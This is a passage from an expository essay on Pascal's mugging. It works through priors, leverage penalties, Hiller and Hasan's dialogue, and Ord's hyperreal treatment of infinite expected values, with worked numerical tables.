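Now suppose that he doesn't know λ. A common way to describe uncertainty about a positive number is a gamma distribution, which has a shape α and a rate β and an average of α/β. Its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ). Averaging e^(−λN) over this distribution gives

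T(N) = (β/(β + N))^α,

which falls only as a power of N. By the tail-sum rule, with an integral in place of the sum, the expected payoff is β/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. In the table, the average value of λ is always 0.5.

| What the victim believes about λ | Chance of a million units or more | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.5 | about 1 in 10²¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ | 2 |
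| Gamma with α = 2, β = 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 |
| Gamma with α = 1, β = 2 | 0.000002 | infinite |
| Gamma with α = 0.5, β = 1 | 0.001 | infinite |

Values of λ close to zero are improbable, but they make the expected payoff 1/λ enormous. When α is 1 or less, the victim gives these values too much weight for the average to be finite.

Experience can make the expected payoff finite. Each payoff the victim observes raises α by 1 and adds its amount to β. If he starts with α = 0.5 and β = 1, his expected payoff is infinite, but after he sees a single payoff of 3 units, the values are 1.5 and 4 and the expected payoff is 8. This gives some support to Karnofsky's appeal to life experience, but it assumes that the mugger's payoffs come from the same distribution as the ones the victim has seen, which a mugger who claims to come from the Seventh Dimension denies.

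In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman found a case in which no finite amount of data keeps expected value finite. He supposed that the logarithm of future consumption has a normal distribution whose spread is unknown. Learning about the spread from limited data turns the thin normal tail into one that falls as a power, much as an unknown λ does. He combined this with a standard utility function under which an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable by a fixed factor each time consumption halves. The value of that unit grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, which outpaces any power. More data make the tail thinner, but it still falls as a power, so the expected value of an extra unit of guaranteed future consumption is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Setting a minimum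 level of consumption makes the expected value finite, but it then depends heavily on where the minimum is.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but argued that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a fat tail and the value of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under Weitzman's utility function, society should pay almost anything to remove even a minute chance of losing all consumption, which Nordhaus thought implausible.

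His second condition offers a solution for climate policy, where there is at least arguably a limit to how bad an outcome can be. The mugger's victim can't use it, because his scale of value is unbounded by assumption. The victim needs a reason to give very little weight to slow rates of decline, and his experience of ordinary payoffs provides one only if the mugger is an ordinary stranger.

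## 2013: evidence and totals under a 1/N penalty

Robin Hanson's suggestion gives the victim a reason for doubt that applies even if the mugger claims magic powers. In a 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's original post, Hanson proposed that worlds where many people get hurt should have little connection with what any random person claims to be able to do. Yudkowsky agreed, because N people can't all have sole control over one another's lives, and in *Pascal's Muggle* he called this rule a leverage penalty. Suppose that at most ten decisions settle each person's fate, and that at most ten people share responsibility for each decision. Then at most 100 people help decide any one fate, so the average person helps decide at most 100 fates. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a randomly chosen person helps decide N or more fates is at most 100/N.

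This count fixes how fast credence must fall, but it allows a constant as high as 100. Yudkowsky's examples use 1/N, which gives every offer an expected value of one life.

### A hole in the sky

In one of his dialogues, the mugger asks for five dollars and promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives. The victim gives this promise a credence of 1/3↑↑↑3 and refuses. The mugger then opens a gap in the sky. The victim still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but now he pays. That morning he would have put the chance of seeing such a thing below one in a billion, so he multiplies his credence by a billion and expects his five dollars to save at least a billion lives.

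The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the promise is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. If credence starts at 1/N, the odds are 1 to N − 1, and evidence with a ratio of L changes them to L to N − 1. The offer is then worth

N × L/(L + N − 1).

For any L above 1, this is less than L and approaches L as N grows. When L is a billion, a promise of 1,000 lives is worth almost exactly 1,000, because the victim now believes it. A promise of a billion lives is worth half a billion, and a promise of a trillion is worth about 999 million. For 3↑↑↑3 or 3↑↑↑4 lives, the value is practically a billion.

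If the victim had a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing the sky open, seeing it can raise credence by at most a factor of a billion. Credence rises that much only if a real magician would be certain to open the sky. If he would do so one time in a thousand, credence rises by a factor of a million.

The same evidence has very different effects under other penalties. The table gives the value of an offer after evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion.

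| Claimed payoff N | Starting credence 1/N² | Starting credence 1/N | Starting credence 10⁻¹⁶/√N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 999 | 999,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10¹² | 0.001 | 999 million | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 100 |
| 10³² | 10⁻²³ | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁴¹ | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ |

If the price is one unit, a victim whose credence starts at 1/N² should pay only when the likelihood ratio is above N + 1, so larger promises require stronger evidence. A victim whose credence starts at 10⁻¹⁶/√N needs less evidence as the promise grows, and none once N is above 10³². If the starting credence is inversely proportional to N, the evidence needed doesn't depend on N. For example, if credence starts at 0.001/N, a ratio slightly above 1,000 is enough for any large promise.

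There is also a limit to how much evidence a person can receive. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of evidence could provide a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10²⁶). He assumes a person receives a million bits a second, each with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, but those assumptions give a limit nearer 10^(4 × 10¹⁶). Both numbers are tiny next to 3↑↑↑3, so under a penalty of 1/N², nothing the mugger could show the victim in a lifetime would justify paying for a promise that large.

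### Acting on a promise without believing it

Under a penalty of exactly 1/N, the victim pays long before he believes the promise. He needs a likelihood ratio of about N to reach even odds. Evidence that strong is often possible for payoffs that merely seem enormous. Yudkowsky imagines a future with room for 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, whose fate depends on the roughly hundred billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior chance of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Anyone who records 226 coin tosses comes to believe in a sequence that was about as improbable. Similarly, looking around the room can convince a person that he is an early human, if hardly anyone else would have the same experiences.

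For a googolplex lives, or 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, no such evidence is available. Yudkowsky uses an example to show that the penalty can therefore lead someone to reject a well-supported theory of physics, as well as a stranger's promise. A physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, if we don't destroy ourselves first. Her colleague rejects the equations because he thinks nobody alive today could have so much influence. She asks whether the effects of everything she does might cancel out, leaving her with no influence on that future, but he doubts that they could cancel so exactly.

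Yudkowsky was also uneasy about a victim who hands over five dollars while believing that the chance of it doing any good is only 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. If the sky opened for him, he would recognize that his view of the world had ruled out such an event, and he would question the prior. Someone whose probabilities are well calibrated should hardly ever see ten-billion-to-one evidence for a claim he had given a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰. If he does, either the evidence is weaker than it looks or the original probability was wrong. Yudkowsky would pay the five dollars and listen to the mugger explain how to estimate probabilities.

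The mugger in the dialogue argues that if the victim would take him seriously after a miracle, the victim must already give the promise far more credence than 1/3↑↑↑3. Yudkowsky answers that he is allowed to be inconsistent, because he can't work out everything his beliefs imply. He might give a theorem a 50 per cent chance of being true, then raise it to 91 per cent after hearing of a lemma that makes the theorem look obvious. But the mugger would have to perform the miracle, because asking the victim to imagine it isn't enough.

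The mugger has the better of this argument. Suppose the victim gives one chance in a billion to seeing the sky open, and knows that he would then put the promise at one in a thousand. His credence now must be at least

10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹².

If he would react the same way to a promise of any size, this is a floor on his credence, and he should pay one unit for any promise above 10¹² units. The theorem doesn't help him, because just hearing the lemma changed his estimate, and he has now heard about the miracle. He can keep the 1/N rate only if his revised credence would also fall as 1/N, which brings back the case of the victim who pays without believing.

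### Adding up every hypothesis

A victim who maximises expected value must also consider payoffs that nobody has mentioned. Yudkowsky noticed that a 1/N penalty does not keep the sum over these payoffs bounded. If there is a 1/N chance of saving N lives, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives, and so on, each possibility adds one expected life, so the total grows without limit.

Chances of 1/N for every N can't belong to mutually exclusive outcomes, because they add up to more than 1. Starting from N = 10, the sum passes 1 at 1/26. But expected value can still be unbounded if we make the chances smaller. Let the chance of saving exactly N lives be 0.608/N², so that the chances for all N add up to 1. Each N then adds 0.608/N lives to the expected value, and these amounts add up without limit. Chances of exactly 1/N are also possible if the payoffs are widely spaced, as in the St. Petersburg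 game.

We can find the error by splitting 1/N² into two factors of 1/N. One is the leverage penalty, the chance that the victim is the one who decides the fate of N others. The other would have to be the probability that the world contains such a decision. But probabilities proportional to 1/N for infinitely many different worlds can't add up to 1. If the victim's probabilities for the worlds had been coherent, the leverage penalty would have made the total finite.

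Yudkowsky's remedy is to combine the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty he had used against the penny exchange. He wrote that the whole sum should then converge, and the proof is short. Suppose that each hypothesis h implies that paying brings a payoff of Nₕ. Give h a weight q(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. Let the victim's credence in h be at most q(h) × c/Nₕ, where c is the same for every hypothesis. Then h adds at most

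Nₕ × q(h) × c/Nₕ = c × q(h)

to the expected value. Adding up all the hypotheses gives at most c times the sum of the weights, so the total is at most c.

Weights of 1/2ᵏ for programs of k bits meet the condition if no program is the beginning of another. Someone who tosses a coin for each bit then produces any given program with probability 1/2ᵏ and can't produce two at once, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The proof works for any weights that add up to at most 1, whether or not they favor simpler programs.

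The next table shows why the victim needs both factors. It uses c = 1 and a list of hypotheses whose payoffs keep growing in the same way.

| Weight q | Payoff N | Value added if credence is q | Value added if credence is 1/N | Value added if credence is q/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1/8 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.25 × 10⁹⁹ | 1 | 1/8 |
| 1/16 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 6.25 × 10⁹⁹⁸ | 1 | 1/16 |
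| Total for the whole list | | no limit | no limit | 1 |

The proof also covers threats, if Nₕ stands for the size of the gain or loss. The victim therefore doesn't need to assume that the chance of the mugger saving N people exactly equals the chance of his killing them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why those chances should balance.

In the comments on the 2007 post, Wei Dai suggested a similar idea, dividing each world's probability among the people in it so that their shares can't add up to more than the world's probability. Dai used the shares to decide how much each person matters, with larger shares for people who are easier to locate. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would matter more if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing at himself. Dai conceded that it would, but said everyone near him would matter more too, by almost as much. Lowering credence instead of value avoids this odd result.

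### The total after evidence

Evidence can raise the total, but only to a finite amount. Let P(E) be the probability that the victim gave to evidence E before he saw it. Bayes' rule multiplies his credence in any hypothesis by at most 1/P(E), so the new total is at most

c/P(E).

If c is 1 and the victim had assigned a probability of one in a billion to seeing the sky open, the total expected value after seeing it is at most a billion lives. That total covers the mugger's offer and every other payoff the victim can think of.

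The limit is often much too high. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so after watching the tosses the victim has a limit of 10³⁰ × c, although he has learned nothing about the mugger. Markov's inequality gives a more useful result. Before the victim sees the evidence, the average of his possible later totals equals his present total, which is at most c. If c is 0.001, he can therefore assign a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 to seeing evidence that raises the total to one unit or more.

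That result depends on the victim being right about what evidence he is likely to see, and a mugger can choose what to show him. A finite total also doesn't cap the value of a single offer, which depends partly on how often liars name each number. Suppose the chance of a true promise of N is q(N)/N, and the chance of a false one is f(N). After the victim hears the promise, the offer is worth at most q(N)/f(N). If f(N) is at least q(N) for every N, no offer is worth more than one unit. If f(N) is q(N)/√N, perhaps because liars avoid enormous numbers, the offer is worth about √N. The total before the promise is at most one unit in both cases.

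### Assumptions behind the finite total

The proof requires credence to fall in proportion to value, but Hanson's argument only makes it fall with the number of people affected. Commenters on the 2007 post soon found cases where the value at stake grows and the number of people doesn't. One mugger threatens to create a factory farm with a vast number of pigs, which can suffer but can't be muggers or victims. Another threatens a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as the deaths of N people. Hanson's argument relies on how many people can decide one another's fates, so it puts no limit on the chance of meeting either mugger.

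The count also assumes that only a few people decide each fate. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* imagines a Matrix Lord, a being who runs our world as a simulation, running many civilisations one after another. He offers a few people in each the chance to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex civilisations. Perhaps one person in a billion receives this offer, so influence over a googolplex people is not especially rare. An enormous number of earlier decisions can affect a later civilisation, so the limit of 100 deciders for each fate no longer applies.

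Even where the assumptions hold, nobody can compute the credences in general. The argument in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* shows why. Suppose the victim considers, for each program that stops, a payoff equal to its output. If some procedure could give him a positive lower bound for each credence, infinitely many of these payoffs would each add more than one unit to the total. The combined penalty keeps the total finite, so no such procedure can exist. The victim can still apply the penalty to a number he recognises, but any general rule he programs will sometimes set credence too high, unless it sets some credences to zero.

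AlexMennen, a LessWrong writer, raises a more basic problem in *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*. Suppose there are N copies of the victim, and one of them meets a real Matrix Lord who controls the fate of all the others. If the victim chooses a policy for every copy, the policy is certain to apply to the copy whose choice matters, so he has no reason to divide by N. A defender of the penalty can answer that a world with N copies and only ordinary frauds is much more likely, and that paying would cost the copies in that world a great deal. But there might be N² copies, of whom N meet real Matrix Lords who each control N fates. The defender can reply by proposing N² copies and no Matrix Lords, and the argument never ends. AlexMennen compares it to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1.

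Hanson's count gives a finite bound only if the expected number of people is finite. If the average person decides at most 100 fates, a policy followed by everyone in a world of M people decides at most 100 × M, so the total over all worlds is at most 100 times the expected number of people. The argument for the penalty does not make that number finite, and weights based on simplicity make it infinite, because some very simple worlds have enormous populations. The same difficulty arises for a single choice if the victim accepts the self-indication assumption, which multiplies each world's weight by the number of observers it contains and so cancels the division by N.

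Yudkowsky had imagined that each world has a fixed amount of "magical reality fluid" to divide among everything in it, a name he chose to signal his own confusion about the idea. If a life counts for less when it gets a smaller share, the total is finite even for a policy that everyone follows. AlexMennen accepts this but sees no strong reason to believe such a quantity exists, and otherwise he doesn't see why an experience should matter less in one part of the universe than in another. Dividing a fixed amount of importance would also cap value, which is incompatible with the victim's unbounded scale.

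## 2023 to 2025: a credence function announced in advance

In Hiller and Hasan's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal just picks a credence function that falls quickly as the promised payoff grows, and announces it before the mugger makes a promise. He makes no claim about how many lives one person can affect.

The mugger starts by asking again how likely he is to keep any promise he might make. Pascal offers a range, from one in 10 quadrillion down to "infinitesimally above zero". The mugger wants a proper lower limit, but Pascal refuses to cover all promises with one figure. He agrees instead to state a separate credence for each number of days of bliss, N:

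p(N) = 1 / (10⁶ × (N + 1,000)).

A promise of one day gets about one chance in a billion, and a promise of 1,000 days gets half that. As the promise grows, the expected value of the offer rises towards a millionth of a day but never reaches it. If Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day, as it was in Bostrom's dialogue, he can refuse every promise.

### The mugger's colleagues

The mugger then asks for the total over everything he might promise. Pascal guesses that the chance of a promise of N days is 1/2ᴺ. This makes the average promise 2 days, and long promises are so rare that Pascal's credence is close to one in a billion for nearly every promise the mugger is likely to make. The total is therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁹ days. Hiller and Hasan give 1 × 10⁻⁹, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

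At this point the mugger's boss walks into the alley. Whenever the mugger would promise N days, she says, 2ᴺ of his colleagues will silently promise Pascal N days each. Pascal has no reason to trust the colleagues less than the mugger, so he gives each of them the same credence. The 2ᴺ colleagues cancel the 1/2ᴺ chance of the promise, and each possible N now adds

10⁻⁶ × N/(N + 1,000)

to the total. For large N this is nearly a millionth of a day, and there are infinitely many N, so the total has no limit. Pascal thinks the story about the colleagues has one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true. He divides the total by 10¹⁸, and it still has no limit.

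The mugger can succeed with a finite promise, without needing the infinite total. With the colleagues, a promise of 26 days is worth 1.7 days to Pascal, so he should hand over his wallet. If Pascal divides by 10¹⁸, the mugger has to promise 84 days instead, which is worth about 1.5 days.

Pascal replies with a new function for promises that come with colleagues:

p(N) = 1 / (10⁶ × (2ᴺ + 1,000)).

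The total drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ days. This time Pascal also divides by 10 quadrillion, which gives 5 × 10⁻²⁴, though the paper prints 1 × 10⁻²⁵. He says he is keeping his wallet, and the mugger concedes that the mathematics can be made to work.

They both overlook what happens when the mugger names a number. The colleagues together promise N × 2ᴺ days, but Pascal's new credence falls only as 1/2ᴺ, so the offer is worth about N/10⁶ days. The table leaves out Pascal's extra divisions.

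| Days promised by each person, N | Mugger alone, first function | With colleagues, first function | With colleagues, new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| 26 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 | 0.000026 |
| 84 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.000084 |
| 2,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁶⁰²⁰⁵⁴ | 2 |

Under the new function, a promise of two million days is worth more than the wallet. Dividing by 10 quadrillion forces the mugger to name a number above 10²², but he can do that too. Capping the value of every offer requires a denominator of N × 2ᴺ instead of 2ᴺ.

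### Does exact proportion recreate the St. Petersburg game?

Pascal now thinks he has four bad options. If his credence has a floor, a large enough promise will get him to pay. If it falls at the same rate as the rewards rise, he believes he is back in something like the St. Petersburg game and should pay. If it falls much faster, he has to keep changing the function as the mugger improves the offer, which is ad hoc. Refusing to give a function is also ad hoc, and would make him wonder whether he can assign probabilities to anything.

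He is mistaken about the second option. Let p(N) = c/N, and let q(N) be the probability that the mugger promises N. The mugger makes exactly one promise, so the values of q(N) add up to 1. Each possible promise contributes q(N) × N × c/N to the total, which is therefore

c × (q(1) + q(2) + q(3) + …) = c.

This holds even if the mugger tends to make enormous promises. Suppose he promises 2 days with probability 1/2, 4 days with probability 1/4, 8 days with probability 1/8, and so on. The average promise is then infinite, but agreeing in advance to whatever he says is still worth c. In the St. Petersburg game, 1/2ᵏ is the chance of receiving the prize of 2ᵏ, so every prize adds 1 to the expected value. In the mugging, c/N is the chance of receiving N once the mugger has promised it, and Pascal must also multiply by the chance of hearing that promise.

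The total in the dialogue diverges because the colleagues multiply the payoff by 2ᴺ while Pascal's credence stays the same, so his credence no longer falls as fast as the payoff grows. As a function of the full payoff of N × 2ᴺ days, his first credence function falls roughly as one divided by the logarithm of the payoff, which is slower than any of the power-law penalties that failed against Bostrom's mugger.

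Hiller and Hasan also call the mugging a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg game because it is easier to set up. The house in St. Petersburg has to supply a coin and show that it has money, while the mugger needs only a small chance of being honest. The offer is also always open. Their mugger tells the reader to imagine that the next person they meet is secretly him, with an unspoken offer in mind. Under exact proportion, the total expected value would still be at most c, because the chances that the next person is silently offering one day, two days, three days and so on can't add up to more than 1.

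Pascal would be right about a mugger who names no number. Suppose the mugger promises only "a great deal", and Pascal assigns a chance of 10⁻⁶/2ᵏ to receiving 2ᵏ days, for every k ≥ 1. The chances add up to a millionth, but each possible payoff adds a millionth of a day to the expected value, which therefore has no limit. Pascal's chances must fall faster here because the same promise could mean any of these payoffs, and all of them count towards the expected value. If he multiplies each chance by a further 1/2ᵏ, as in Yudkowsky's combined penalty, the expected value is a millionth of a day.

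### Penalising the words or the value

A penalty based on the number the mugger says aloud can fail even without silent colleagues. Let N be that number and V the total value Pascal would receive if everything the mugger said were true. If Pascal's credence is c/N, the offer's expected value is c × V/N, which is bounded only if V grows no faster than N. The table uses c = 10⁻⁶.

| What "N" stands for in the offer | Whole value V, in days | Value if credence is c/N | Value if credence is c/V |
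|---|---|---|---|
| N days | N | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| N billion years | 365 billion × N | 365,000 | 0.000001 |
| N days from each of N people | N² | N/1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| N days from each of 2ᴺ people | N × 2ᴺ | 2ᴺ/1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Changing the unit from days to billions of years raises the ceiling from a millionth of a day to 365,000 days, or about 1,000 years. The last two rows have no ceiling. A penalty on V gives the same answer however the mugger words his offer.

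It is also harder to apply, because Pascal has to account for how long the bliss lasts, how good it is, how many people promise it and whatever else comes with it. Another odd consequence is that two people with the same evidence can disagree about a fact only because they disagree about its value. Suppose a stranger says he can save N pigs from suffering, and one listener thinks that pigs matter while another thinks that they don't. The first must doubt the stranger more and more as N grows, but the second applies no such penalty.

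### Choosing a rate in order to refuse

The mugger accuses Pascal of two things: changing his function halfway through, and choosing the new one just to keep his wallet.

Pascal can easily defend changing his function. The first one was for one man promising N days, and he says he would have answered differently had he known about the boss. A promise of N days from each of 2ᴺ people is a different claim, so he can give it a different credence without contradicting himself. He would not have needed to change the function if he had made his credence fall with the total value promised from the start.

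Choosing a function in order to refuse is harder to justify. In his original post, Yudkowsky asked whether one possible penalty was true, not only whether it solved the problem. Pascal's credence should likewise reflect whether he thinks the stranger will deliver, and the amount of money in his own wallet is no evidence about that. If he would choose a different function after finding an extra 10 livres in his pocket, the function doesn't describe what he believes. A constant set just below the price has this problem because it changes with the price. The requirement that credence fall at least as fast as 1/V avoids it, since it is the same for every price.

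In Pascal's favour, decision theorists often infer people's credences from the bets they would accept. If he is certain he would not give up one day for a promise of 10¹⁸, and he maximises expected value, his credence in that promise is at most 10⁻¹⁸. His sense that the offer is bad may also be more reliable than a figure such as 10⁻¹⁶ he made up on the spot. The mugger wants him to trust the figure over his intuition but gives him no reason to.

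Still, Pascal can't infer his credences from his refusals and then use those credences to justify the refusals. By the same reasoning, a homeowner who disliked paying for insurance could conclude that floods never happen. Pascal's intuitions are also too coarse to determine how fast his credence should fall. He would refuse promises of 10¹⁸ and 10³⁰ days, and a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ × (ln N)/N for a promise of N days is consistent with both refusals. But the expected value would still grow without bound, so he would have to accept a large enough promise. Any finite list of refusals is compatible with a function that eventually falls too slowly.

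Hiller and Hasan do give one reason for doubt that doesn't depend on wanting to refuse. Someone who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss would have little reason to take a wallet, so the attempt to take it is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. But a magician who can produce 10³⁰ days needs a wallet about as little as one who can produce 10¹⁸. The attempt therefore lowers Pascal's credence by about the same factor for every promise, without making it fall faster as the promise grows.

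In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld looks for protection in the mistakes Pascal is likely to make. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, given how they look, and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell the two kinds apart, so whichever kind he guesses, the chance that the mugger is honest averages about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger hears Pascal's estimate, p, and promises 1.5/p days.

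| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Value by his estimate | Value by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | about 7,500 |

If Pascal plans ahead, he should refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. This strange plan follows from how the mugger sets the promise. When Pascal's estimate of the mugger's honesty is low, it is probably too low, and the mugger has responded to it by promising ten thousand times as much.

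In this example, the estimates fall in exact proportion to the promise (p is always 1.5/N) because the mugger fits the promise to the estimate. Pascal's average credence is the same for both promises, but someone who recorded a series of these offers might mistakenly conclude that he has the penalty Branwen recommended. An exactly proportional penalty protects Pascal only if the size of the promise lowers his credence.

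Allowing for error in Pascal's estimate doesn't make credence fall fast enough to keep expected value bounded. When his estimate is 10⁻¹⁶, he should cut the offer's value by about half. That is enough to make him refuse a mugger who promises 1.5 expected days, but Bostrom's mugger promised 100, which is still worth about 50 after the cut. Russell's Arnauld admits that wider errors would justify a larger cut, but also that the cut will always be finite, so some offers will always be worth taking.

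### Rewards for refusing

In Hiller and Hasan's own solution, which doesn't need a penalty, a stranger asks Pascal to imagine turning down 1,000 quadrillion days. One of the colleagues might then give him that many days because he refused. The mugger calls this outlandish, but Pascal can't see why it would be less likely than the mugger keeping his word.

Let a(N) be Pascal's credence that he will receive N days if he pays, and r(N) his credence that he will receive them if he refuses. He should pay only if

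N × (a(N) − r(N)) > w.

If the two credences are equal, the left side is zero, and he keeps his wallet. This holds even if neither credence can fall below 10⁻¹⁶, so Hiller and Hasan don't have to explain why credence should fall as the promised payoff grows.

They call a possibility salient if the decision-maker has included it in the calculation. On their account, the mugger tricks Pascal by making the remote rewards for paying salient and leaving out the equally remote rewards for refusing. Pascal may ignore a tiny chance of a reward only if he can find a matching chance for the opposite choice. If there are many such chances, he has to match them one by one.

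This is different from ignoring all small probabilities. Driving a car has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions and a smaller chance of making it better, so the driver should count the difference. In another case, the mugger divides the danger that he will knock Pascal out into countless chances, one for each quadrillionth of a second. Each is negligible, but Pascal steps back because doing so reduces all of them and no opposite effect cancels that reduction.

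Yudkowsky had considered this kind of answer in 2007. He thought it worked against the original wager, where the rewards were infinite and every god had a rival, but not against finite payoffs. If the chances don't cancel exactly, the tiny difference between them determines what an expected-value maximiser does. Suppose a(N) is 10⁻¹⁶ and r(N) is lower by one part in a million. The difference is 10⁻²², so if the promise is 10²⁴ days, paying gives Pascal 100 more expected days than not paying. To be safe against every promise, he needs the difference to be at most w/N, so the 1/N limit now applies to the gap between two credences instead of to a single credence.

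Refusing could instead be more likely to bring the reward, by the same 10⁻²². Pascal should then refuse the mugger even if he lost 99 days by doing so.

Hiller and Hasan reply that some of these possibilities may be more likely in an objective sense, but Pascal has no reason to favour either side. The reply works if he thinks a gap of 10⁻²² is equally likely to favour paying or refusing, because the expected gap is then zero and he keeps his wallet. But if he is even 50.0001 per cent confident that the gap favours paying, the expected gap is 2 × 10⁻²⁸, and a promise of 10³⁰ days is worth 200 days in expectation.

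The mugger's word seems to be enough to upset an exact balance between paying and refusing. When a reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that the chances of disaster from each cancel out, another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third answered that this rule may not hold for someone whose first statement is an outrageous and profitable lie. That is a good reason to trust him less than other people, and perhaps even to think that his promise makes the promised payoff less likely, but not to think that it makes exactly no difference. Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that if the two sides don't have equal expected value, Pascal should perhaps take the offer.

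### Comparing infinite totals

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) offers a way to compare totals that have no finite limit. The standard approach gives all of them the value +∞, so a ticket for the St. Petersburg game is worth no more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting one.

Ord instead uses hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinities. To value the St. Petersburg game, he goes through the possible payoffs in order. A payoff of 1 unit adds nothing, because the game never pays that. A payoff of 2 adds 1, a payoff of 3 adds nothing, and a payoff of 4 adds 1. The running totals are

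0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

so the total up to a payoff of n is log₂ n, rounded down. Ord then lets the sum run up to ω, an infinite number that he represents by the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. The game is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This is larger than every finite number but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, and Ord calls it a lesser infinity.

How fast a lottery's tail falls affects its value on this method. The earlier lottery with a tail of 1/(N ln N) is worth about ln ln ω, infinitely less than the St. Petersburg game.

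A victim with one wallet could use these values to choose between two muggers. If both offered him the St. Petersburg game and he thought one was twice as likely to pay, that mugger's offer would be worth twice as much. The standard approach wouldn't let him rank the two offers. Ord's method also weakens one argument for capping value, which is that options with infinite totals can't be compared.

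The theory doesn't give the victim a reason to refuse. A trillionth of log₂ ω is still more than any finite amount, so he should give up everything he has for a one-in-a-trillion chance at the game. Ord accepts that the theory is fanatical in this sense, and notes that Bostrom's mugging raises a similar problem with finite amounts. His best guess at a solution is that there are limits on what morality can demand, so a person may sometimes choose the worse option. That might excuse someone who won't pay five dollars to save strangers' lives, but it helps Pascal less, because he wants the happy days for himself and is asking what would be best for him.

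The values also depend on how the victim does the sum. If he adds up the St. Petersburg game toss by toss, each toss adds 1 and the total is ω. Even if he adds it up payoff by payoff, as Ord does, doubling every prize gives a total 2 units less than double the original. The prizes are then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and each adds 2 to the total, but one fewer of them fits below any given payoff. Ord recognises that the method has trouble with doubled payoffs, and suggests adding up over probabilities instead, from the worst outcome to the best.

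The victim could also be certain to regret the trade, because if he swapped a guaranteed reward of log₂ ω for a ticket of the same value, he would end up with a finite prize. Ord thinks we may have to give up the principle that an option can't be worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

None of this applies to a single named promise, which always has a finite value. A victim whose credence falls too slowly loses even when no infinite sum is involved.

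Hyperreal numbers might help Pascal more as credences. Ord sketches a theory of infinitesimal probabilities, meant for events such as a coin landing heads forever. If Pascal applied it to the mugger's promise, he could make sense of his first answer, "infinitesimally above zero". With a credence of 1/ω, a promise of any finite payoff N would be worth N/ω, which is less than any ordinary price. His credence would still be above zero, as the principle of regularity requires.

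But no evidence with a finite likelihood ratio could then convince him that he was wrong. If the sky opened and he multiplied his credence by a billion, it would be 10⁹/ω, which is still infinitesimal, so he would keep turning down even an honest magician. He would also be protected only against finite promises. A promise of 2ω days would have an expected value of two days, and he should hand over his wallet.
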